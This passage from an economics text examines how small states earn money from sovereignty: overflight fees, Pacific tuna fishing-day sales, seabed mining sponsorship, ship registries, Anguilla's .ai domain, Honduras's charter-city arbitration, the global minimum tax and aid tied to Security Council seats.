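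At $700, Afghanistan may therefore be charging much less than the detour costs, and some experts cited by عزیزي think the fee is too low. A fee of $3,800 on 2,000 flights a week would raise about $395 million a year, or around $9 per resident, if every airline kept flying over the country. But foreign governments could cite ICAO's cost principle against a large increase, because Afghanistan provides almost no service. The United States eased its restrictions on flights over Afghanistan in 2023 and could tighten them again, which would keep American airlines away whatever the fee.

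A state that closes its whole airspace also loses its income from overflight fees. Ibrahim Adlan, Sudan's former civil aviation director, estimated in Sudan Tribune (2026) that the country lost between $12 million and $35 million a month in these fees during a closure of nearly three years.

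## Pacific tuna and seabed minerals

Overflight fees bring Afghanistan less than $2 per resident a year, while tuna brings Kiribati, a chain of atolls in the central Pacific, more than $1,000. Pacific island governments have the legal right to license fishing in a vast area of ocean, and eight of them coordinate how they sell access. A few have also tried to earn money from metals on the seabed further out. They own nothing there, so they can offer a mining company only their legal sponsorship.

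### What a 200-mile zone lets a state charge for

A coastal state controls the first 12 nautical miles of sea almost as fully as its land. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there to 200 miles, and foreign ships may pass through it freely but need permission to fish. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state sets the total catch in this zone, sells licences to foreign boats, decides what equipment they may use and can require them to carry observers. Its officers may board and arrest a boat that breaks the rules, but must release it promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond.

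A single remote island, however small, can generate a circular zone of about 431,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of California. Kiribati's zones together cover more than 4,000 times its land area.

The United States at first refused to accept that these rights covered tuna, because tuna migrate between zones. In 1984 Solomon Islands seized an American tuna boat, the Jeannette Diana, and the United States responded by banning imports of Solomon Islands fish. The next year Kiribati sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union for less than $2 million a year. Although the sum was small, the deal gave the United States a much stronger reason to pay for access, because American officials didn't want a Soviet fleet in the central Pacific. In 1987 the United States signed a treaty with the island states worth about $12 million a year, most of it government aid.

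### How the Vessel Day Scheme works

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. They have worked together on fishing since 1982, and since late 2007 they have sold access by the day. Tokelau, a territory of New Zealand, takes part too. The main scheme covers purse seiners, large boats that surround a school of fish with a net. These boats catch mostly skipjack, the usual species in canned tuna.

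The members cap the total number of fishing days at around 45,000 a year. A boat longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days for each day it fishes, and a boat shorter than 50 metres uses half a day.

They then divide the days among themselves using a formula that combines past fishing in each zone with estimates of how much tuna lives there. Each government sells its own days and keeps the money. The members agreed on a minimum price of $5,000 a day, later raised it to $6,000, and have charged at least $8,000 since 2015, though many days sell for considerably more.

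A government that runs out of fishing days can buy some from another member. This is useful because skipjack follow warm water, moving east towards Kiribati in El Niño years and west towards Papua New Guinea in La Niña years. Some members also pool their days, so a fleet can buy one day and use it in several zones.

Every boat carries a satellite transponder, which shows how long it spends in each zone. Owners don't pay for days when they weren't fishing, which has led to disputes over boats that were supposedly only passing through. Since 2010 the members have required an observer on every purse seiner, although they suspended this during the pandemic. If a government sells more days than it has, the excess comes off its allowance for a later year. A boat that fishes illegally can lose its good standing on a regional register, which shuts it out of the other members' waters as well. Australia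 supplies patrol boats, and larger navies help with surveillance flights.

### What the fees bring in

Members earned about $60 million from the fishery in 2010 and around $500 million a year by the late 2010s, and revenue was still near that level in the early 2020s. Spread over 45,000 fishing days, revenue rose from about $1,300 to $11,100 a day. Higher fish prices don't explain the increase, because revenue had already risen several times over by 2015, when skipjack sold for about as much as in 2010.

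If a boat catches 30 tonnes of tuna a day and sells it for $1,500 a tonne, the day's catch is worth $45,000. On those figures, the owners of the fishing grounds used to get about 3% of the catch's value and now get about 25%.

Some governments depend on the money much more than others. The table gives rounded averages for 2015–2018, based on *Pathways to sustaining tuna-dependent Pacific Island economies during climate change* (Johann Bell and colleagues, 2021). The per-resident figures use approximate populations.

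| | Tuna access fees per year | Share of government revenue | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | $134m | 5% | $15 |
| Kiribati | $128m | 71% | $1,100 |
| Federated States of Micronesia | $68m | 48% | $650 |
| Tokelau | $13m | 84% | $9,000 |

Papua New Guinea and Kiribati earn nearly the same amount from tuna fees, but Papua New Guinea has more than 70 times as many people. The fees could replace a good part of lost wages in an atoll state, but not in a populous country that owned just as much of the fishery.

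### Why the tuna cartel held

Most commodity cartels fail because members secretly undercut each other. Under the Vessel Day Scheme, a member gains little by cutting its price. A government with 5,000 days that can sell them all at $8,000 each would lose money by asking for $7,000. It could cheat by selling extra days, but the boats would show up in the satellite data.

The Nauru Agreement countries control the waters where purse seiners catch most of the western and central Pacific's skipjack. If they cut the catch, outsiders can't easily increase supply the way they did when Chile's nitrate producers cut output, because nobody can open a new tuna ground. Fleets could go to the Indian Ocean or the eastern Pacific, but other boats already fish there. The members also bar licensed boats from certain pockets of high seas between their zones, which closes off some of the nearest alternatives.

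Holding back fish costs less than holding back metal, because it leaves no stockpile like Congo's unsold cobalt. Unused fishing days expire at the end of the year, while the fish stay in the sea and breed. Limiting days also protects the stock, which makes it awkward for foreign governments to attack the scheme as a cartel.

A similar scheme for longliners, which catch larger tuna on lines with thousands of hooks, has been much less successful. Longliners can work profitably on the high seas, where no coastal state can charge them. Both schemes have many of the same members and use the same methods, so the difference in success is probably due to how easily the boats can leave the members' waters.

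The members' leverage over purse seiners is also limited, because they can shut boats out but can't make the owners buy fishing days they don't want. In 2015 the American fleet agreed to pay about $90 million for the following year's access, including a government contribution. Tuna prices then fell, and the boat owners asked to buy fewer days. The islands withheld licences from January 2016, which kept nearly 40 boats out of the fishery, and the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In March, after two months, the two sides settled on a smaller purchase.

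Foreign taxpayers may ultimately pay some of the fees, since several governments subsidise their fishing fleets. A government that subsidises a fleet to keep a presence in the Pacific may tolerate higher fees than a company would.

### Warmer water and better boats

Bell and colleagues estimate that if greenhouse gas emissions are high, more tuna will move to the high seas by 2050. The purse-seine catch in the waters of ten Pacific island states and territories would fall by 20% on average across their simulations, with a range of 10 to 30%. Access fees would drop by about $90 million a year, assuming they fall in line with catches. With lower emissions, the catch would fall by only 3%, and it might rise.

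The loss could exceed $90 million, because a fleet that finds more fish on the high seas also has a better alternative to buying fishing days. The longline scheme suggests how much this alternative matters. The shift would also strain relations within the cartel, since western members such as Papua New Guinea would lose more fish than Kiribati. Bell and colleagues propose that the islands negotiate to keep their present share of the benefits wherever the fish go, but distant-water fishing nations sit on the commission that would have to agree.

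Rising seas threaten the zones less than people once feared. Pacific leaders declared in 2021 that their maritime zones would not shrink if coastlines retreated, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states don't have to update their published boundaries as the sea rises.

A limit on fishing days becomes weaker as technology improves. If better sonar and software raised the catch per day by 3% a year, 45,000 days would yield 34% more fish after a decade. The members would have to cut the total to about 33,500 days to keep the catch the same. They needn't lose money, because each day would be worth more to a boat owner, and owners of crewless boats could afford to pay even more. A convincing factory-made tuna would hurt the members far more, as synthetic nitrogen hurt Chile's nitrate exports.

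### Why a seabed miner needs a sponsor

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls the Area, belongs to no state. The Convention makes its minerals the "common heritage" of humankind and puts the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, in charge of them. The Authority has more than 170 members, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). All of them sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy. A 36-member Council negotiates the mining rules and approves contracts.

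Companies are most interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps that lie on the seabed and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The richest known fields are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody has yet mined the nodules commercially.

A private company can't get a contract from the Authority without a member state as its sponsor. Only states are bound by the Convention, so the sponsor has to supervise the company under its own laws. Nauru's concerns about the legal risk led the Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for advice. The Chamber replied in 2011 that a sponsor isn't liable for damage if it has taken proper care to regulate the company, and that the same standard applies to rich and poor states.

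Poor states can also offer mining companies access to reserved areas of the seabed. When a rich country's company applies to explore for nodules, it generally has to identify two areas of similar value. The International Seabed Authority reserves one of them for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its planned mining arm. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, gained access to reserved areas through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, each of which holds an exploration contract for about 75,000 square kilometres.

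The sponsors' expected income is modest. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Tonga would receive $2 for each tonne of nodules, less than half a percent of the estimated value. At a million tonnes a year, that comes to $2 million, or about $20 per resident. Congo, by comparison, charges a 10% royalty on its cobalt. The Authority would collect a separate royalty on the nodules and share it among all countries, but its members haven't agreed on how.

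The price is low partly because sponsors compete with each other, much as many governments compete to register ships. Any developing member can sponsor a company in the reserved areas. Bahrain, for example, is sponsoring an application by another company, Impossible Metals. Nauru and Tonga gained bargaining power once The Metals Company had spent years exploring under their sponsorship, because withdrawing sponsorship can put the whole contract at risk. But they receive the payment per tonne only if mining starts, so delay hurts them too.

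The Cook Islands is better placed because it has nodules within its own 200-mile zone, where it can issue licences, set the royalty and refuse any company. A state-owned company also has an exploration contract in the Area. In 2022 the government licensed three companies to explore the country's own zone. Until they start mining, it earns mainly licence fees.

### Nauru's two-year deadline

Nauru tried to speed up the writing of the mining regulations in June 2021. Under a 1994 agreement that amended the Convention's mining provisions, a member whose company plans to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. Nauru's request set a deadline of 9 July 2023.

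The Council missed the deadline, then set a target of 2025 and missed that too. Many members argued that considering an application didn't oblige them to approve it, and that nobody should mine without regulations. Nauru had made deep-sea mining urgent for the Council after years of discussion, but it couldn't force the other members to agree.

As of July 2026 the regulations were still unfinished. IISD reports that the Council was working from a third revision of a combined text, with disputes remaining over environmental costs, coastal states' rights and how to share the income. By then, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The Authority's technical commission said many companies were spending much less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of rules for this. The Assembly next meets in July 2027.

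Some of the resistance comes from countries that mine the same metals on land. According to IISD, Oceans North, a conservation group, has warned that seabed mining could cost land-based producers $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn. African members want a commission to study such losses, but in July the Council again failed to agree on how to elect it. Nauru's gain could therefore come partly at the expense of Congo and other poor mining countries.

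### How the United States licenses mining itself

The United States never ratified the Convention. A 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the US ocean agency, NOAA, license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. Congress intended the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The law was little used for decades.

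In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply under this law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters, and the company applied within days. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining without the Authority's approval would break international law. A NOAA rule that took effect in January 2026 lets companies apply for exploration and mining at the same time.

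The Metals Company now has two applications. The table's sources are Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* (2026), which includes a company statement, and NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the official notice.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Company seeks to | explore and mine | explore |
| Size | about 65,000 km² | about 122,000 km² |
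| Estimated nodules | 619 million tonnes | 1.02 billion tonnes |
| Public notice | 19 August 2026 | 23 December 2025 |
| Certification | decision expected by mid-December 2026 | 26 May 2026 |
| Environmental review | draft statement to follow certification | began in August 2026 |
| Final approval | pending | pending |

*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) describes the December decision as one on the licence and permit themselves. But certification would only open the final environmental review and another round of public comments, according to a summary of the company's November earnings call (Hupp, 2026, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*).

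Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over the certification of Area B, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026) lists applications from three other companies, American Metal Resources, SeaX and American Deep Sea Minerals.

The same document contains a NOAA letter identifying three tuna fisheries in Area B. NOAA wasn't aware of any specific effects on them, but its fisheries scientists reported large gaps in the data. The Metals Company cites modelling in which most disturbed sediment settles within 10 metres of the mining machine's tracks. If the modelling is wrong, island states could lose tuna income because of a mine that pays them nothing.

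### What an American permit leaves out

The American route reduces what Nauru can ask for its sponsorship. Suppose a mine would be worth 100 with a contract from the Authority but only 80 with an American permit, because lenders and customers would worry about lawsuits. Nauru's sponsorship then adds at most 20. The sponsorship adds even less while the Authority has no mining rules, since the company can't yet mine under an Authority contract. Countries that block the rules to protect the seabed also make the American route more attractive.

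The Metals Company is keeping open the options of mining through the Authority and mining under American law. In 2025 it signed new agreements with Nauru and Tonga and said they would continue to benefit if it mined under American law. In July 2026 the Authority extended the exploration contract of the company's Nauruan subsidiary. IISD reports that Greenpeace objected that the company had used data gathered under the Authority's contracts to support its American application. Applications outside the Authority's system overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries.

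The Authority has struggled to respond. In January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. None reported a problem, and the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber over the inquiry. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain its procedures to the subsidiaries and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Later that month the Authority's members failed to agree on whether to ask the Chamber for an opinion about mining outside the Convention.

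Other countries could still make an American permit less valuable. The Convention's members have agreed not to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the Convention's rules. The Metals Company depends on Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, for its mining operation, and may send its first nodules to a Japanese plant run by PAMCO. Both countries are members. But Hupp reports that Japan's government plans to pay up to half the cost of adapting the plant, which suggests it may accept the nodules.

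Money may be a bigger obstacle for now. The Metals Company and Allseas have cut the estimated cost of reaching first production from $800 million to $300 million. The Metals Company had $123 million of cash and available credit in November, and its shares had fallen 77% from their one-year high. Early exploration rights also sell cheaply. In November 2026 one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres of American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). At that rate, about $47 per square kilometre, the minimum price of one day's tuna fishing would cover 170 square kilometres.

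The United States once rejected island states' rights over tuna much as it now rejects the Authority's control of the seabed. It gave way on tuna because its boats had to enter the islands' waters, where Solomon Islands could seize them, and because the Soviet Union offered to buy access. The nodules lie thousands of kilometres from Nauru, which has no right to arrest a mining ship there.

A Chinese competitor might give American companies more reason to want the Authority's approval. A licence under the 1980 law excludes only Americans and companies from countries that agree to respect it. China holds exploration contracts from the Authority and has urged members to finish the mining rules. If China later sent ships to a field that NOAA had licensed to an American company, that company would have no internationally recognised title to support an objection.

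## Ship registries, internet domains and special legal zones

When Nauru sponsors a seabed mining company, it sells legal authority rather than minerals. Other governments also sell jurisdiction. Some register foreign ships under their law, some let a developer write most of the law for a piece of land, and some rent out their internet domain. These cost little to supply, so they appeal to a country that has few minerals and can no longer sell its people's labor.

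Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register foreign ships. Anguilla, a British territory and not a state, sells internet addresses ending in .ai. Honduras let investors set up zones with their own rules and then tried to abolish them.

### Flags for foreign ships

The high seas belong to no country, so a ship there comes under the law of the state whose flag it flies. That state sets the rules on safety, crew and ownership, and other governments mostly have to leave the ship alone. Any navy may board a ship without a nationality, so owners need a flag, but it doesn't have to be their own country's. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag without defining one, and even landlocked states may register ships.

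Greece, China and Japan own the largest fleets, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest ship registers, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD. These three registers are open, meaning they accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. The table takes their market shares from The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), which puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.44 billion deadweight tons. The last two columns show what each government would get for every cent it received per ton, using approximate populations.

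| | Share of world tonnage | Who runs the registry | Income per cent charged | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.4% | private company in Virginia | $4.2m | $0.75 |
| Panama | 15.2% | Panama's maritime authority | $3.7m | $0.80 |
| Marshall Islands | 12.5% | private company in Virginia | $3.1m | $76 |

A few cents a ton would matter a great deal to the Marshall Islands, which has about 40,000 people, and very little to Liberia.

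There are few public figures on how much registry income reaches the treasury. A UN panel that investigated Liberia in 2001 put the government's income from the registry, including fees from registering companies, at roughly $18 million a year, or about $11,000 for each of some 1,600 ships. The panel also found that President Charles Taylor's government had used some of the money to get around an arms embargo. Panama charges an annual tax of about 10 cents per net ton (a measure of cargo space), plus some fixed fees. The tax on a large bulk carrier of 60,000 net tons would be about $6,000, or about seven hours' income if the ship earns $20,000 a day.

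The companies that run these registries have some of the bargaining power. International Registries, an American company, ran Liberia's registry for decades and developed another in the Marshall Islands from 1990, while Liberia was at war. It later fell out with Charles Taylor's government and lost the Liberian contract, but it kept the Marshall Islands registry, now the world's third largest. A government that quarrels with its operator keeps the legal right to register ships, but the operator may take the staff and customers to another flag.

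### What foreign ports will accept

A flag is worth little to a shipowner if ports turn the ship away. Port inspectors can detain an unsafe ship whatever its nationality. European and North Atlantic countries coordinate their inspections under the Paris MOU, and Asian and Pacific countries under a similar agreement, the Tokyo MOU. Both groups sort flags into white, grey and black lists according to their ships' records, and ships with a poorly ranked flag can expect more inspections.

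Panama is on the Paris grey list and the Tokyo white list. Its maritime directorate found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, Lloyd's List reports. Panama responded by setting age limits. It also removed ships in Iran's "shadow fleet", which carries oil in breach of sanctions. Its fleet shrank by 1.9%.

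Louis Sola, who has chaired the US Federal Maritime Commission, praised the removals. The commission had begun an inquiry into lax registries in 2025 and can recommend barring a country's ships from American ports. Panama could more easily give up a few old tankers than risk such a ban.

Owners of ships that Panama rejects can look for a less demanding flag, and some operate them under registrations that no government has authorised. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is preparing non-binding guidelines on ship registration, partly to deal with such fraud, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

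Port inspections also protect established registries from new competitors. If a trusted flag saves the bulk carrier two days of delay a year, that is worth $40,000, far more than Panama's tax. A new registry can match the tax at once, but it needs years of safe ships to build a comparable record. This may help explain why three flags hold 45% of the world's tonnage even though almost any state could offer one. None of the three can charge close to $40,000, though, because an owner can move between them.

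Automation could remove one of the main attractions of an open registry. Many owners chose foreign flags to hire cheaper foreign crews, but a ship with no crew offers no such saving. A registry might instead attract owners by approving crewless ships before other registries do. The IMO has been working on a non-binding code for autonomous ships, which UNCTAD expected it to finish in 2026. Even so, a port could still refuse entry to crewless ships.

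### Anguilla's .ai domain

National internet domains use two-letter codes from an international list of countries and territories. Anguilla, which has about 15,000 people, has the code AI and has had the .ai domain since 1995. For nearly three decades, the domain rarely brought in more than 5% of government revenue, according to *Anguilla strikes digital gold*, from the University of the West Indies' Five Islands campus. Technology companies wanted .ai addresses after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though Anguilla had done nothing to create this demand.

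Moreau (2024) reported for the International Monetary Fund, in *An AI-Powered Boost to Anguilla's Revenues*, that .ai domain registrations rose from 144,000 in 2022 to 354,000 in 2023. The income figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from Anguilla Focus' *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*, and the latest from its *.ai revenue on course to surpass 2025 after half-year total hits EC$196.8m* (2026). The Eastern Caribbean dollar is fixed at 2.70 to the US dollar.

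| | Income, EC$ million | Income, US$ million | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 86.8 | 32 | just over 20% |
| 2024 | 104.3 | 39 | – |
| 2025 | 230.5 | 85 | nearly half (expected) |
| January–June 2026 | 196.8 | 73 | – |

Anguilla's .ai income in 2025 was almost $5,700 per resident. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, this year's will be $146 million, or about $9,700 per resident. Domain Name Wire's *.ai namespace hits 1 million domain names* (2026) put Anguilla's expected revenue from all sources this year at about $220 million, and $146 million is two-thirds of that. The true share is probably nearer half, because the budget is unlikely to have allowed for so much domain income, and any extra would raise total revenue too.

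Anguilla's income from the .ai domain could fall quickly if companies stopped registering new names. Domain Name Wire estimates a wholesale price of $140 for the minimum two-year registration. The American company Identity Digital, which manages the domain, takes 10%, leaving Anguilla $126. If every owner renewed and nobody registered a new name, the million names registered by January 2026 would bring in about $63 million a year, less than half the current pace. Income would fall further as some AI start-ups failed and let their names lapse.

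The government has not been able to forecast its .ai revenue. At the end of 2024 it expected EC$132 million in 2025 and EC$145.5 million in 2027, but actual revenue in 2025 was far above both figures. An equally large shortfall would leave it unable to pay for anything permanent it had started.

Only Anguilla can issue .ai addresses, whereas shipowners can choose among many countries' flags. A new company can still choose .com or one of hundreds of other endings, so Anguilla can't charge newcomers much more than they think the two letters are worth. A company that has used its .ai address for years is in a weaker position, because moving would break links and email addresses and confuse customers. Anguilla could charge such companies more at renewal, though word of this would put off new ones.

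Seizing Anguilla's .ai domain would be difficult. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, normally leaves national domains alone. In 2016 an American appeals court refused to let people with judgments against Iran take over its .ir domain. But Britain remains responsible for Anguilla and can legislate for it. The domain also depends on its code staying on the international list of country codes. Britain's 2024 agreement to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius raised doubts about the future of .io, another domain popular with technology companies, because the territory behind the code might cease to exist.

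Few poor states can copy Anguilla. They already have their two letters, and most spell nothing that a foreign company wants.

### Honduras's self-governing zones

In 2011 Honduras created special regions with their own laws, based on the American economist Paul Romer's idea of "charter cities". The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. That December, Congress dismissed four judges who had ruled against the scheme, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution to allow a similar one, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article strongly opposed to the zones. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in 2014.

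The new zones are known as ZEDEs, from the Spanish for employment and economic development zones. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), by the arbitration tribunal now hearing a claim against Honduras, describes how they worked. A zone had wide autonomy, but national law still covered defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and some other matters. Honduras Próspera, an American company, applied on 29 December 2017 to open a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán, and the committee in charge of the zones certified it the same day. The zone's charter provided for tax incentives, a private arbitration centre, and the zone's own police, prosecutors and prisons.

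Honduras Próspera planned to resell what Honduras had granted it. According to its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument in the case, the company would charge residents for "governance-as-a-service" and make money from developing land. It raised over $166 million.

Honduras expected to benefit mainly through investment and jobs, and the law required Hondurans to make up 90% of the workers in the zone. If machines did the work in a zone, as at an automated smelter, a government would have to ask for money instead, such as a share of the fees or of the rise in land values.

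### How the deal bound later governments

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the law behind them. It also voted to remove them from the constitution, but never held the second vote required in the next session. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole scheme had been unconstitutional from the start.

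Earlier governments had made several promises that were meant to survive a change of this kind:

- The 2013 law provided that, if Congress repealed it, it would stay in force for investors with stability agreements, for at least ten years.
- Próspera's stability agreement, from March 2021, runs until January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first. The two sides amended it in November 2021, the month of the election.
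- A treaty with Kuwait guarantees the zones' legal framework for 50 years. Próspera claims the same guarantee under "most favoured nation" clauses, which entitle one country's investors to treatment as good as another's.
- CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement with the United States and other countries, lets American investors take Honduras to international arbitration.

The stability agreement would end in April 2032 under its own terms. The Kuwaiti guarantee matters because a new city is likely to earn most of its profits after that.

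Próspera began arbitration in December 2022 at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. It originally sought as much as $10.7 billion, according to Simson's *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (2026). In October 2025 it asked the tribunal to restore its rights or, failing that, to award it $1.63 billion. Centroamérica360's *Congreso Nacional de Honduras aprueba el presupuesto de 2025 en un madrugón* puts Honduras's 2025 budget at about $17 billion.

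| | Amount | Share of Honduras's 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Money Próspera says it raised | $166m | 1% |
| Claim since October 2025 | $1.63bn | 10% |
| Original claim, at most | $10.7bn | 63% |

The current claim is about ten times the money raised because Próspera bases it on the profits it expected to make. A government that sells jurisdiction for decades may therefore owe far more for taking it back than the country received.

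The tribunal has not decided whether Honduras owes anything. Honduras argues that the stability agreement doesn't bind the republic. Próspera replies that the state invited it to invest and that the Supreme Court had previously upheld the zones. Próspera accuses Castro's government of stacking the court that later ruled against the zones, but the earlier ruling in their favour came after Congress had dismissed judges who opposed them. Próspera also cites a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named opposition to the zones as a main reason for their vote. The poll shows that these voters had other priorities, but they may still have opposed the zones.

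Honduras has lost two procedural rulings. It argued that Próspera should have gone to Honduran courts first, but the tribunal found that Honduras had given up this requirement by signing CAFTA-DR, under which investors must waive local lawsuits before starting arbitration. In April 2026 ICSID published a second decision, in which the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's other objections separately from the main case (Mealey's, *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026).

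Leaving ICSID didn't help either, because Honduras's withdrawal took effect in August 2024, long after the case had begun. President Nasry Asfura, Castro's successor, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026 to reassure investors. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports critics' warnings that rejoining would expose the country to more large claims. Membership resumed on 16 August, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

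Próspera can't move its land or buildings, so the obsolescing bargain should have favoured Honduras. Arbitration gives some bargaining power back to the investor. ICSID members must enforce a monetary award as if their own courts had made it, so a winning company can pursue some of a state's commercial assets abroad. This makes it easier to coerce Honduras without military force.

The zone is still operating. In September 2026 it announced that it had appointed a civil prosecutor, and the government's lawyers considered legal action (Sarmiento, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, 2026). They then filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, which proposed talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). Even after the repeal, Honduras is still bound by its promises to the investor, whose zone is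 still not secure.

### Competition and the global minimum tax

A government that sells lenient law competes with every other government that could pass the same law. As with neighbouring data centre sites, each can win the customer by undercutting the rest, so the price falls towards the small cost of supplying the law. The governments would earn more by agreeing on a minimum price, as the Pacific tuna states did, but another government could join the market simply by passing a law.

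Established registries in richer countries also face this competition. Greece's register fell to tenth in the world after its tonnage dropped by 4.4%. *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong*, a Lloyd's List article carried by New Republic Liberia, cites this as a sign of pressure from open flags.

Powerful states can also make the product worthless by refusing to recognise its benefits at home. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 governments backed in 2021, was an attempt to do this to tax havens. It aims to make multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country.

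Suppose a group makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 2%. Ignoring deductions for local staff and buildings, the host collects 2, and the group's home country can collect the other 13 needed to reach the 15% minimum tax. If the host raised its own rate to 15%, the group would still pay 15, but the host would keep all of it. A low rate therefore no longer attracts the company, and it costs the host 13 in revenue. Large companies can still save tax through some credits and subsidies, and smaller ones fall outside the minimum tax rules. The rules also exempt most income from international shipping, so they have affected the sale of ship registrations less.

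The minimum tax can help poor states raise rates without losing large investors to a neighbour, but how much it helps depends on the countries where those investors have their headquarters. The United States objected to rules that let other countries collect the difference when an American company is taxed below the minimum, and in January 2026 the negotiating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from them. A host country may still charge those groups 15% itself. If it charges 2%, the United States applies its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which Congress can change. US tax policy therefore largely determines how much an American AI company saves by moving profits to a small low-tax country.

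## Votes in international bodies

Governments negotiate many of the rules on tax, shipping and seabed mining in international bodies, many of which give a small poor state the same vote as a large rich one. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. A vote costs nothing to produce, and a government can trade it for aid or other favours.

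### Where equal votes matter

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the bodies that lend the most money, give members votes mainly in proportion to their financial stake. The United States has about 16% of the IMF's votes, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. In the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution.

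No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations outside the UN's own budget and appointments. In May 2026 it endorsed the International Court of Justice's opinion that failing to protect the planet from climate change violates international law. The vote was 141 to 8 with 28 abstentions, according to Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. The United States voted against the resolution, which imposed no new obligations on it. Vanuatu, which led the effort, wanted an international register of climate damage, but that provision was dropped during negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* (2026).

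Even where a vote is binding, what a government can get for it depends on how many other governments would sell theirs. A power that needs four more votes and has forty undecided governments to choose from can approach the four that ask for the least. A government should therefore be able to get more for its vote in a small body.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

The Security Council has only 15 members. Ten of them are elected for two years and can't serve consecutive terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members.

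Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, measured whether developing countries received more aid while they held one of these seats. They used records of American aid from 1946 to 2001 and of UN aid from 1960 to 2001, and estimated

ln(Aid) = a + b × Member + controls

where Member is 1 in the years a country sits on the Council and 0 in other years. The controls remove each country's usual level of aid and worldwide changes from year to year, so b shows how a country's aid differs from its own norm while it is a member. For American aid b was 0.466, and since e^0.466 is 1.59, aid rose by 59%. UN aid rose by 8%, too little to rule out chance.

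Rising prominence could win a country both a Security Council seat and more aid, even if it never sold its vote. To test this explanation, Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest mentions, but nearly 170% more in the third with the most. Rising prominence is unlikely to explain this difference, because countries campaign for seats years in advance and can't arrange to be members during a crisis.

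The timing also suggests that the seat itself attracted the money. The table converts the estimates into percentage changes from a country's usual level.

| | Change in American aid |
|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the Council | +55% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% |
| First year after leaving | +22% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% |

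Only the increases in the election year and the second year of the term are statistically significant. If donors had learned more about a member's needs, aid should have stayed high after its term ended.

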